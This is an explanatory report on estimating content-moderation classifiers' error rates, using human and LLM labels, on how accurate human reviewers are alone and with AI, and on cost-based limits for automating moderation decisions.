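*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a simulation for the Reserve Bank of Australia's text classifier in which taking 60 texts from each of ten bands reduced the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014. In a simulation with comments from news sites, Wei and colleagues saved up to half the labels when estimating how many toxic comments a crude keyword filter missed. The filter caught only 33% of them. They recommend using bands with equal numbers of comments and labelling a small pilot sample from each to find where the remaining labels will improve the estimate most. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) covers importance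 sampling, a related method for rare categories that gives texts different chances of selection and then corrects for the differences.

A second classifier can sort the comments into bands, and it needn't be very accurate. If it sorts them badly, the company saves fewer labels, but the estimate remains unbiased because people still judge every sampled comment. Wei and colleagues trained such a classifier on one Reddit forum and used it on six others, where they estimated savings of 15% to 42%.

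However, their intervals for those forums look too narrow. They labelled 400 visible comments from each, and their 1.5% figure for a legal advice forum corresponds to six personal attacks. They give an interval of 1.25% to 1.75%, which implies a recall of 81% to 86%. A Wilson interval for 6 in 400 runs from 0.7% to 3.2%, which would put recall between about 70% and 92%. Stratification can't explain the difference, since they estimate that it reduced the number of labels needed there by only a third.

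### Extending a human sample with a language model

An LLM can label every comment for much less than people would charge, but the company can't treat its labels as human ones. In one of Arawjo's simulations, an LLM's labels agreed with people's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, which researchers usually call almost perfect. Statistical tests on the LLM's labels still showed differences that didn't exist about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A company that compared two languages this way might try to fix a gap that exists only in the LLM's labels.

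Prediction-powered inference corrects for the LLM's errors with a small human sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a simple form for yes-or-no labels:

corrected share = LLM's share on the unread texts − (LLM's share in the sample − people's share in the sample)

Suppose the company has 10,000 flagged comments, and people label a random 400 of them. They label 91% of the 400 as violations and the LLM labels 88%, so the LLM's figure is three points too low. The LLM labels 89% of the other 9,600 as violations. Adding the three points gives an estimated precision of 92%.

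The correction works even if the company doesn't know why the LLM is too lenient. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the LLM's contribution by a weight, which is close to zero if the LLM's labels barely help predict people's labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the LLM is biased.

How much the LLM helps depends on ρ, the correlation between its labels and people's. With *n* human labels among *N* texts, Arawjo gives the number of human labels that the combined estimate is worth:

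effective sample = *n* / (1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*))

If ρ² is 0.4, the 400 labels are equivalent to about 650. A measured precision of 92% would then have an interval of roughly 89.7% to 93.8%, which still doesn't show that precision is at least 90%. If ρ² is 0.6, the labels are equivalent to about 940, and the interval of 90.1% to 93.6% just meets the target. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not using the LLM at all if it is below 0.2.

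Even a ρ² of 0.2 is hard to reach when violations are rare. Consider an LLM that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless comments. Its ρ² is about 0.65 in a corpus where half the comments are violations. Among the unflagged comments of the earlier example, where only 0.4% are violations, its ρ² falls to about 0.2 because most of the comments it flags are harmless. The LLM would be more useful there for sorting the comments into bands for people to read.

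The method can also fail if the human sample is very small. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that *PPI++* (2023) guarantees better intervals than human labels alone only when the sample is large. With a small sample, the company must use the same few labels both to judge the LLM and to estimate the error rate. In the paper's test on protein data, the model's predictions correlated at 0.81 with the true labels, yet with 20 labels the standard method's 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

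Arawjo sets a minimum of 15 human labels per group and recommends at least 30. If precision is near 92%, 30 flags would contain only two or three wrong ones, which is too few to learn much about the LLM's mistakes.

The human-labelled sample gives a fair estimate of the error rate only if it is random and the company doesn't use it to improve the LLM's instructions. If someone rewrites the prompt after seeing where the LLM and the labellers disagreed, the LLM will look better on those comments than on the rest. Examples in the prompt can also bias the LLM. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports that an LLM accepted far more answers when most of the examples were of answers to accept, which raised the measured accuracy on one question-answering test by 26.8 points. The same imbalance towards examples to reject had no such effect.

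Each slice needs its own correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes another method, which estimates the LLM's recall and false positive rate from human labels and uses them to adjust its count. Suppose a company measures these rates only in English and applies them to Dutch. The LLM has a recall of 80% in both languages, but its false positive rate is 2% in English and 4% in Dutch. If 2% of Dutch comments are violations, the English rates would give a corrected estimate of 4.5%.

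In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used the same correction for two models whose exam answers an LLM was marking. In biology, the LLM was much better at marking one model's answers than the other's, and the corrected comparison gave high confidence that the less accurate model was the more accurate one.

### Estimating accuracy without any labels

Some methods try to predict a classifier's accuracy on a new corpus from its scores alone. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) tests many of them on BERT models that classify reviews as positive or not, moving each model between IMDb film reviews, Rotten Tomatoes film reviews and Yelp business reviews. The table shows how many points off the accuracy predictions were for three established methods and for a naive baseline that predicts no change.

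| Model moved from | To | No change | ATC | DoC | LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Rotten Tomatoes | 4.4 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| IMDb | Yelp | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | IMDb | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Yelp | IMDb | 7.6 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| Yelp | Rotten Tomatoes | 9.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 8.1 |

DoC, which compares the classifier's average confidence on the two corpora, was never worse than assuming no change, but never beat it by more than three points. Some methods that the researchers adapted from related tasks did best on the models trained on Yelp, but one adapted method was wrong by around 70 points in four of the six cases. Without labels, a company cannot know which method will suit its own text.

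Errors of two to seven points might be acceptable for sorting reviews, but they are too large for detecting rare abuse, because the classifier in the 2% example is wrong on only 2.4% of all comments. An estimate of its accuracy also would not measure its recall.

Without labels or further assumptions, no method can determine a classifier's error rate from its scores. If two newspapers receive the same comments but only one allows swearing, the same classifier produces identical scores at both but makes different mistakes, so no calculation from the scores can tell the newspapers apart. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves more generally that additional unlabelled text can't reveal how the labels relate to it. Methods without labels can work if the company has good reason to believe that only one thing has changed, such as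 the prevalence. Otherwise, a shift in the scores is a reason to draw a new labelled sample, but stable scores don't show that accuracy has held up.

### Common mistakes

Vendors' test sets often leave out difficult texts. Copyleaks (2025) reports 99.97% precision and 98.48% recall for its moderation model on 20,000 English texts written by its own quality team. The company says it removed subjectivity by discarding borderline texts and keeping only those on which two outside LLMs also agreed. A newspaper's moderators can't discard borderline comments. Signs that a test set has been filtered this way are words such as "definitive" or "unanimous" in its description, and labellers who disagree far more often on the newspaper's own comments than on the test set.

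Another common flaw is a test set with too many violations, such as the Copyleaks texts, half of which were violations. A classifier with the same recall and a false positive rate of 1% would have a precision of 99% on a set like that, but only 67% where 2% of comments are violations. If violations are far more common in the test set than in a random sample of the company's text, the company can correct for this by recalculating precision with the share found in its sample.

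A pooled average hides the error rates of the slices with the fewest decisions. Meta removes hundreds of millions of spam items from Facebook in a quarter, but fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement, so it measures precision separately for each and then adds up the mistakes. If 200 million spam removals were 99% correct and 8 million violence removals were 80% correct, pooled precision would be 98.3%. Applying that figure to the violence removals would suggest about 140,000 mistakes, when there were really 1.6 million. When the overall figure is almost equal to that of the largest slice, the other slices should be checked separately.

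Labels from people who have seen the model's answers make the model look more accurate than it is. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowdworkers assign themes to 200 quotations from community discussions about Covid-19, with five people judging each. When the workers labelled without help, GPT-4's average F1 against their majority labels was 0.47. When other workers saw GPT-4's suggestions first, its F1 against their labels was 0.79, although the model's answers were the same.

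The suggestions also changed how common the themes appeared to be. The theme of basing decisions on data went from 4 quotations to 19. The workers saved no time, but they felt more confident in their answers. The effect may be smaller for clear-cut rules, since this task was deliberately subjective, and for experts, who might resist suggestions better. A company can check for this effect by giving some of the same comments to new labellers who can't see the classifier's answers. If the classifier's answers match theirs much less often than they match the original labels, the original labels are unfit for measuring the classifier's errors.

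## How accurate human reviewers are, alone and with a classifier

Human review helps only if the reviewer is more accurate than the classifier on the same texts, or at least corrects more errors than they introduce. Companies often treat human review as the safe option when a classifier isn't accurate enough, but whether reviewers meet this standard depends on the task, how they work and how their employer measures their accuracy.

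### Measuring a reviewer

A company can have a more experienced colleague recheck a sample of a reviewer's decisions. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from a professional association for moderation workers, describes sampling as a common way to measure quality. The guide counts a removal under the wrong policy as an error, whereas a yes-or-no test of a classifier would count it as correct. A company that compares reviewers with a classifier therefore needs to define errors the same way for both.

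Alternatively, two reviewers can judge the same texts independently, and the company can count how often they agree. This needs no expert, but it measures consistency rather than accuracy, since two reviewers who misread the policy in the same way will agree and both be wrong. Disagreement is more informative because when two reviewers answer a yes-or-no question differently, one of them must be wrong. Their average error rate is therefore at least half their disagreement rate.

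*Venire* (2024) cites two studies in which moderators of large Reddit forums judged comments from their own forums. They disagreed on 23% of 222 comments in the first study and 13% of 134 in the second. If each comment had one correct answer, the moderators were wrong on average at least 11.5% of the time in the first study and 6.5% in the second. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does, was only 0.46 in the first study, because moderators removing the same share of comments at random would have agreed on about 57% of them.

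Disagreement is also common in ordinary moderation work. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) examined 4.3 million moderation log entries from 24 Reddit forums and found that moderators disputed one case in seven. Almost half of the disputed cases involved an automated decision, so the figure partly reflects people disagreeing with software. However, a log shows a dispute only if someone acts on the case a second time, and most wrong decisions may never be reviewed again.

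When violations are rare, overall agreement can be high even though reviewers seldom agree on what is a violation. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a set of about 24,000 tweets for which the crowdsourcing service reported 92% agreement. Only 5% of the tweets were called hate speech by a majority of their labellers, and only 1.3% by all of them.

Toxicity judgments also depend on who the reviewers are. According to *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023), African American and LGBTQ raters judged a set of news comments more toxic than a control group did. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) reports that amateurs were more likely than experts to call a text toxic. A publisher that replaces its own moderators with an outside team may therefore see removals rise even if the comments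 and the policy stay the same.

### What disagreement does to a classifier's score

Gordon and colleagues examined how a toxicity classifier would score if every rater's opinion counted. They used 1.8 million comments, each rated by 4 to 10 people for Jigsaw. Developers normally treat the majority vote as the correct answer. By that standard, the best published model had an AUC of 0.95, where 1 is perfect.

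Some disagreement comes from slips rather than differences of opinion. To estimate how much, the researchers used about 100,000 ratings in which people judged a comment that they had already judged before. Suppose that a rater departs from their usual answer with probability *p*. Two answers to the same question then differ with probability *r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), so:

*p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2

Raters contradicted themselves 29% of the time on comments that they called toxic by about six votes to four, which implies a slip rate, *p*, of about 18%. Correcting for these slips turns a six-to-four vote into a split of about two to one. The researchers drew ten answers for each comment from the corrected split and compared the classifier's answer with all ten, instead of with a single majority vote.

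When scored against individual raters' judgements, a classifier with a design popular in a public competition fell from an AUC of 0.97 to 0.73. The researchers then tested a hypothetical classifier that always matched the majority of raters, which they regard as the best possible for a classifier that must give one answer per comment. It also scored 0.73, with a precision of 77% and a recall of 49%, so about half of all individual "toxic" judgements concerned comments that most raters considered harmless.

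The 0.73 estimate depends on how much disagreement one attributes to slips. It would be 0.70 without any correction and 0.81 with another method of estimating slips. The loss is much smaller where the answers are clear. When the task was to identify which meaning of a word a sentence used, the imaginary classifier still agreed with 99.7% of the corrected answers.

The same limit applies to human moderators, though these results are sometimes taken as a reason to prefer them. A moderator must also accept or reject each comment, and either decision will displease everyone who holds the other view. At most, the study shows that a high score against majority votes doesn't mean readers will agree with the decisions.

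A company with a written policy may not need that agreement. In Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021), an article about the study, Gordon and his colleagues doubt that more precise definitions would solve the problem, because raters may suppress their real views to give the "right" answer. But a moderator enforcing a newspaper's rules should set personal views aside and give the answer the rules require. The newspaper should treat disagreement as error where its policy gives a clear answer, and rewrite the policy where it doesn't.

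### People and AI models on the same videos

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi et al., 2025) compared professional reviewers with six multimodal models, which are LLMs that can process images or video as well as text. The task was brand safety: identifying videos that advertisers don't want their ads to appear beside. The 1,500 videos were split equally among three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. About 55% of the videos belonged to the category they were checked for.

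| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | $974 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.91 | $56 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.91 | $28 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.90 | $28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | $25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.87 | $419 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | $459 |

Human reviewers cost about 39 times as much as the cheapest model, but only about twice as much as GPT-4o or Llama. The more expensive models were no more accurate than the cheap ones. Most of the models' costs came from processing images and video, so the ratio for written comments could be quite different.

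The reviewers' F1 score was 0.98 and Gemini-2.0-Flash's was 0.91, but their false positive rates differed much more. Precision and recall imply that the reviewers wrongly flagged about 2% of the safe videos and the model about 23%. If both kept their recall and false positive rates where only 2% of items were violations, about half of the reviewers' flags would be right, compared with 8% of the model's.

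This comparison favoured the reviewers because their own answers served as the correct labels, except where a senior colleague who checked a sample had changed them. If a reviewer made a mistake that the senior colleague didn't correct, a model that gave the right answer would lose a point. Levi and colleagues don't say whether the senior colleague could see the reviewers' answers when judging the videos. Seeing them could have raised the reviewers' score, just as seeing GPT-4's suggestions made labellers agree with GPT-4 in the study by Schroeder and colleagues. A fairer test would have new experts label the videos without seeing either set of answers.

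All the researchers work for Zefr, which sells brand-safety services to advertisers, and they recommend combining human review with AI, which they describe as typical of their industry. But they published the dataset, so others can check the labels. They used the models without training them for the task. All six models are now several releases old, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate today's best models are. Meta, for example, claims that its AI makes 13% fewer errors than people.

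The individual mistakes are more useful to a company than the ranking. All six models classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and two did the same with a lawn care company's video titled "grass dealer". The reviewers avoided both mistakes, but one reviewer failed to recognise a fictional serial killer as a case of death and injury, which every model got right. People and models can therefore correct each other, provided the person checking an answer can notice when it is wrong.

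### When a person checks the classifier's answer

A reviewer who sees the classifier's answer first may judge a text differently from one who doesn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. It can lead people to follow wrong advice and miss problems the software didn't flag.

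Wrong AI suggestions can greatly reduce reviewers' accuracy. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong suggestion that appeared to come from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, falling from 82.3% to 45.5%.

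Other experiments have found weaker effects or none. Of the studies covered in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four didn't. All four that found none had experts doing tasks that matched their normal work, while many of the others paid crowdworkers to make unfamiliar judgements they had no stake in. A newspaper's own moderators may therefore resist bad suggestions better than crowdworkers do, though the results for radiologists show that the newspaper can't count on this.

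Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested several ways to make checking more reliable. They asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had actually prepared the figures themselves and inserted errors. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, so rejecting every figure would have given 57% accuracy. The participants' accuracy was between 66% and 68%.

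How often they noticed an error depended on its type. They caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for reporting emissions. Classifiers' mistakes on comments are often like the last kind, because a reviewer must know the policy to recognise them.

A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no difference, perhaps because it was small or they were already trying their best. Whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong also made no difference. People who distrusted AI were more accurate than people who liked it, because they accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also rejected more correct ones.

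When participants had to supply the right value for every figure they rejected, they rejected fewer. They missed more errors but also wrongly changed fewer correct figures, so accuracy hardly changed. Similarly, a moderation tool that lets reviewers accept the classifier's decision with one click but requires a written reason for reversing it will probably reduce both correct and mistaken reversals. A company that mainly wants reviewers to find the classifier's mistakes should make it equally easy to agree or disagree.

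A warning may not be enough to make reviewers more careful. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervising an AI agent caught 39% of its hidden errors before they had seen its work fail an automatic check, and 40% afterwards. The tasks differed in difficulty, so the warning may still have had a small effect.

### Rare errors and short deadlines

The experiments by Dratsch and Beck contained far more wrong answers than a reviewer would see from a good classifier. If 98% of flags are right, a reviewer should agree with 49 flags for every one they should reject. Misses among unflagged comments may be rarer still, as in the earlier example with 2% prevalence.

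Attention tends to suffer under such conditions. *Readability Research* (2021) reports that people's performance gets worse over time in tasks with simple items, a fast pace and few targets to find, an effect that differs from ordinary tiredness. In a 1948 experiment, Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional jumps. *Human Cognition through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* (2020) reports that later laboratory studies found substantial declines within sessions of 30 to 60 minutes. Results from dull laboratory tasks may not apply to a busy office.

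People are also less willing to report a positive when positives are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes a field experiment in which labellers received feedback on items with known answers. When the share of positives among these items rose from 20% to 50%, labellers missed fewer positives but raised more false alarms. A company more concerned about misses could use this effect by adding known violations to its reviewers' queue, though the reviewers would probably also remove more harmless comments.

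The researchers also asked labellers how likely an item was to be positive, instead of for a yes or no. They combined several people's estimates and corrected them using the items with known answers. Even with only 20% positives in the feedback, this reduced the miss rate to about 9%, the lowest of the methods they compared.

Time pressure makes careful checking harder still. Moderators in India told a researcher at the University of Queensland (2025) that they routinely had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, which left 15 to 20 seconds for each. They also had to apply long guidelines to material from other continents. If the Guardian's moderators had tried to read all its comments in 2016, they would have had less than six seconds for each.

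Reviewers with too little time may be right to skip some checks. *Queue & AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a reviewer decides how carefully to check each AI draft, based on how risky it looks and how many others are waiting. As the queue grows, the best policy is to pass more medium-risk drafts unchecked. The model's reviewer already makes the best use of limited time, so training or warnings would not change the result. To have those drafts checked, a company must hire more reviewers or send them fewer drafts.

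### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collects 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expresses the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, to combine different kinds of task. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the analysis for generative AI, such as LLMs, and covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. The table gives the average results with their 95% confidence intervals.

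| People and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

AI usually helped people, but the two together usually did worse than the better of them alone. So a vendor can truthfully say that its tool makes moderators more accurate even if the tool would be more accurate without them. To find out, the company must also measure the classifier alone, but only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis include that comparison.

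The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One team of researchers used the same experimental design for three tasks, two of which show this difference.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
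|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Detecting fake reviews is the closer parallel to comment moderation, because both involve judging text. People did little better than guessing on their own, and by overruling the AI they raised the overall error rate from 27% to 31%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people know when to trust the AI only if they are good at the task themselves. That is plausible, but the analysis doesn't test it.

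In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. The results are therefore evidence against having a person check every decision, but they provide little evidence about giving people and software different cases. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, which is too few to draw a conclusion. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, because those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

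Another weakness of the newer analysis is that AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a model from another company agreed with 90% of the decisions in the first round of selection and 83% in the second. But the main results match those of the 2024 analysis, and without the most unusual experiments, people working with AI still show a loss of 0.20 against the better of people or AI alone. In the 2024 analysis, it made no significant difference whether the AI explained its answers, but in the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that did.

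In the 2026 analysis, generative AI alone did significantly better than people alone on tasks that involved choosing between options, which may be the most important change for moderation. If that also holds for a company's comments, a moderator who checks every decision would probably make the results worse on average.

### When review adds accuracy

Whether review improves a set of flags depends on three figures that a company can measure with an audit sample. Write *w* for the share of flags that are wrong, *c* for the share of wrong flags that the reviewer reverses, and *o* for the share of correct flags that the reviewer reverses by mistake. Review increases accuracy if:

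*wc* > (1 − *w*)*o*

Suppose a reviewer reverses 80% of wrong flags and 5% of correct ones. In the earlier example, the classifier makes 3,560 flags, of which 1,960 are wrong. The reviewer saves 1,568 harmless comments and lets 80 violations through. If the same reviewer gets 10,000 flags from a classifier with 98% precision, only 200 are wrong. The reviewer corrects 160 of those but also lets through 490 of the 9,800 violations, so review adds 330 errors. The company might still want review if a wrong removal does more than about three times as much harm as a missed violation.

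Reviewers can choose more accurately which flags to reverse when they have information the classifier lacks. In the Zefr study, Gemini-2.0-Flash had an F1 score of 0.79 for death, injury and conflict with only the text that accompanied a video, and 0.91 with the pictures as well. A moderator who can read the article and the rest of the thread has a similar advantage over a classifier that receives one comment at a time. Alipour and colleagues found that disputed cases often involved trolling or organised raids on a forum, where a user's intent isn't clear from the text. A moderator who sees only that text also has to guess the intent.

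Review also works better when the reviewer's mistakes differ from the classifier's. *Power Echoes* (2026) gives some evidence that they often do. In an experiment with 50 people who moderated conflicts between parties of unequal power, AI suggestions weakened four of the moderators' biases and removed one, but strengthened another and introduced a new one. A reviewer who records a judgement before seeing the classifier's answer can't copy its mistakes. The company can then send any cases where the two disagree to a second reviewer.

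A second or third opinion helps most when the errors are careless slips. If three reviewers are each right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right 97% of the time. Voting doesn't correct errors that all three make because they have misunderstood the policy.

Reviewers need enough time to read the text and the authority to overrule the classifier. A company can check both by adding deliberately wrong flags to the queue and measuring how many the reviewers reverse. If they reverse very few, the review offers little protection, no matter how many people do it.

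### The strain of reviewing

Levi and colleagues note that researchers have documented harm to the well-being of people who review disturbing material, but the $974 in their comparison covers only the reviewers' time. Autonomy, secure pay, support from colleagues and respect within the company can help moderators cope, but don't reduce the amount of abuse they have to read.

A classifier reduces the number of comments that people read, but a larger share of those comments are abusive. At the pace reported from India, a moderator who read every comment on a site with 2% prevalence would see about 30 violations in a shift of 1,500 items. A moderator who read only the example classifier's flags would see about 670, or 1,470 if the classifier had 98% precision. Reviewers therefore read more abuse and correct fewer mistakes as the classifier becomes more precise. If the material is disturbing,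 this is a strong reason to let a highly precise classifier remove comments without review and have people check only a sample.

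## Setting the acceptable error rate

A company can calculate the highest error rate at which automation is still cheaper than review. For one slice of its work, let *e* be the classifier's error rate, *h* the reviewer's error rate, *L* the cost of a wrong decision and *r* the cost of one review. An automated decision costs *eL* on average, and a reviewed decision costs *r* + *hL*. Automation is cheaper when *eL* < *r* + *hL*, and dividing by *L* gives the limit:

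*e* < *h* + *r*/*L*

Suppose a review costs $0.50 and reviewers get 4% of decisions wrong. If a wrong decision costs $10, the limit on the classifier's error rate is 4% + $0.50/$10 = 9%. If it costs $200, the limit is 4% + $0.50/$200 = 4.25%. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) derives an equivalent rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Lonkar also notes that review may not be worth its cost at any error rate. In this example, it never is if a wrong decision costs about 52 cents or less.

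The limit is always higher than the human error rate, *h*, so the rule lets a classifier make more mistakes than the people it replaces. At $10 per mistake, it allows more than twice as many, because the saving on review outweighs the cost of the extra errors.

The company needs to measure *h* with reviewers working as they would in practice. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) assumes that reviewers are perfect. If the company also set *h* to zero, the limit for $200 decisions would be 0.25% instead of 4.25%. With a classifier that was wrong 2% of the time, it would then pay for human review that doubled its error rate to 4%.

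Automation also has a cost because people must audit some of the decisions. If the company rechecks 5% of them at $0.50 each, it spends 2.5 cents per decision, and the acceptable error rate when each error costs $10 falls from 9% to 8.75%. Audits can cost much more. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) simulated audits on three sets of financial transactions. The software decided between 67% and 84% of cases alone, but the audits added review work equal to roughly 9% to 24% of all cases.

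### Separate costs for wrong removals and misses

A single *L* treats both kinds of error as equally costly. Let *F* be the cost of a false positive and *M* the cost of a miss, and consider only the flagged comments. As before, *w* is the share of flags that are wrong, and the reviewer reverses a share *c* of the wrong flags and a share *o* of the correct ones. Review saves *wcF* per flag and loses (1 − *w*)*oM*, so the classifier should act alone when:

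*w* < (*r* + *oM*) / (*cF* + *oM*)

For the reviewer in the earlier example, *c* is 80% and *o* is 5%. With *F* = $10 and *M* = $20, the limit is 16.7%. In the corpus with 2% violating comments, 55% of the classifier's flags are wrong, so people should check them. A classifier with 98% precision could remove comments without human review.

The unflagged comments in the same corpus call for the opposite decision. Only 400 of the 96,440 are violations, and reading all 96,440 would cost $48,220. Even if reviewers caught every violation, the review would be worthwhile only if each miss cost more than about $121. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) applies the same kind of comparison to single cases instead of whole slices.

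### Estimating the costs

The company can start estimating *F*, the cost of a false positive, from appeals and lost subscriptions. If one in ten people whose comments it wrongly rejects appeals, and each appeal takes $3 of staff time, that adds $0.30 to *F*. If one in a hundred cancels a subscription that would have earned $170, that adds $1.70. The company can measure the loss from cancellations by comparing cancellation rates between people whose comments it wrongly rejected and similar readers whose comments it accepted.

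So far *F* includes only the company's own cost of $2. The person who lost the comment was also harmed, and if the company values that harm at $8, *F* rises to $10. In other uses, the harm to the person can be much larger than the company's cost, for example when a classifier wrongly marks an insurance claim as fraudulent and the claimant can't pay for a repair.

*F* also depends on what the software does with a flag. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) simulates how each action affects harmful content, user activity and engagement, and assumes that demoting a post makes it less visible without changing how its author behaves later. A ban affects the author more, so a company should estimate *F* separately for hiding a comment, deleting it and banning its author.

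The harm from a miss depends partly on how many people see it. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) measures the harm of a violating post by its expected views. If a newspaper valued the harm of each view at one cent, a missed comment with 2,000 views would cost $20. The newspaper should estimate views from comments that stayed up, because those it removed quickly had little time to be seen.

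Legal risk is harder to convert into a cost per error. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates that, with moderators at $20 an hour, preventing 80% of exposure to German hate speech would cost about $21 million a year. That is less than half the maximum fine of €50 million under NetzDG, a German law on illegal content, which suggests that moderation is affordable. To estimate the expected legal cost of a miss, though, a company should multiply the likely fine, rather than the maximum, by its probability and divide by the number of misses. A 1% yearly chance of a $5 million fine, spread over 50,000 misses, adds $1 to *M*.

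*r* can be checked against the same wage of $20 an hour, at which $0.50 pays for 90 seconds of work. At the 15 to 20 seconds per item that moderators in India described, a review would cost about 10 cents, and the limit for $10 decisions would fall from 9% to 5%. That assumes *h* stays at 4%, which is unlikely if reviewers have to hurry.

### How much a wrong estimate matters

Misestimating *L* changes the limit most when *L* is small. If the true cost of a mistake is $5 instead of $10, the limit is 14% instead of 9%. If it is $100 instead of $200, the limit moves only from 4.25% to 4.5%. At $200, underestimating *h* by one point distorts the limit as much as overestimating *L* fivefold. A company with expensive errors should therefore focus on measuring its reviewers' error rate.

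The table shows the highest acceptable share of wrong flags for the earlier reviewer, with each cost halved or doubled.

| | Miss costs $10 | Miss costs $20 | Miss costs $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive costs $5 | 22% | 30% | 42% |
| False positive costs $10 | 12% | 17% | 25% |
| False positive costs $20 | 6% | 9% | 14% |

The limits differ by a factor of seven, but the decision may be the same under all of them. A classifier needs review in every cell if 55% of its flags are wrong, and in none if 2% are. Better cost estimates are worth getting only if the measured error rate falls between the lowest and highest limits.

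It can be easier to calculate the value of *L* above which review is worthwhile. If the classifier makes more errors than the reviewer, that value is *r*/(*e* − *h*). With *e* at 6% and *h* at 4%, it is $25. Managers who can't say what a mistake costs may still agree that it is well above or well below $25.

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tests how such a break-even point moves on 15 datasets, none of them text. With the cost of a false positive set at 1, raising the estimated cost of a miss tenfold, from 5 to 50, raised the highest cost at which review was still worthwhile about fivefold, from 0.82 to 4.35. The paper gives two different average costs, 0.340 and 0.510, for a method that never uses review, so its exact figures deserve some caution.

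### An absolute limit or an improvement on the present process

The cheapest option may still have an unacceptable error rate. A company can instead set an absolute limit on errors, such as no more than 3% wrong decisions, whether a person or the classifier makes them. Reviewers who get 4% wrong would also exceed this limit. If neither meets the limit, the company would have to improve its process or stop offering the service, as newspapers do when they close comment threads they don't have the staff to moderate.

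Meeting a fixed target can depend on the reviewers as much as on the software. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on payments in SNAP, the US food-aid programme, in which an AI flags errors and people correct them. When people reviewed only the payments the AI flagged, 21 jurisdictions reached the target if reviewers corrected every real error among them, and 17 did if reviewers corrected 60%.

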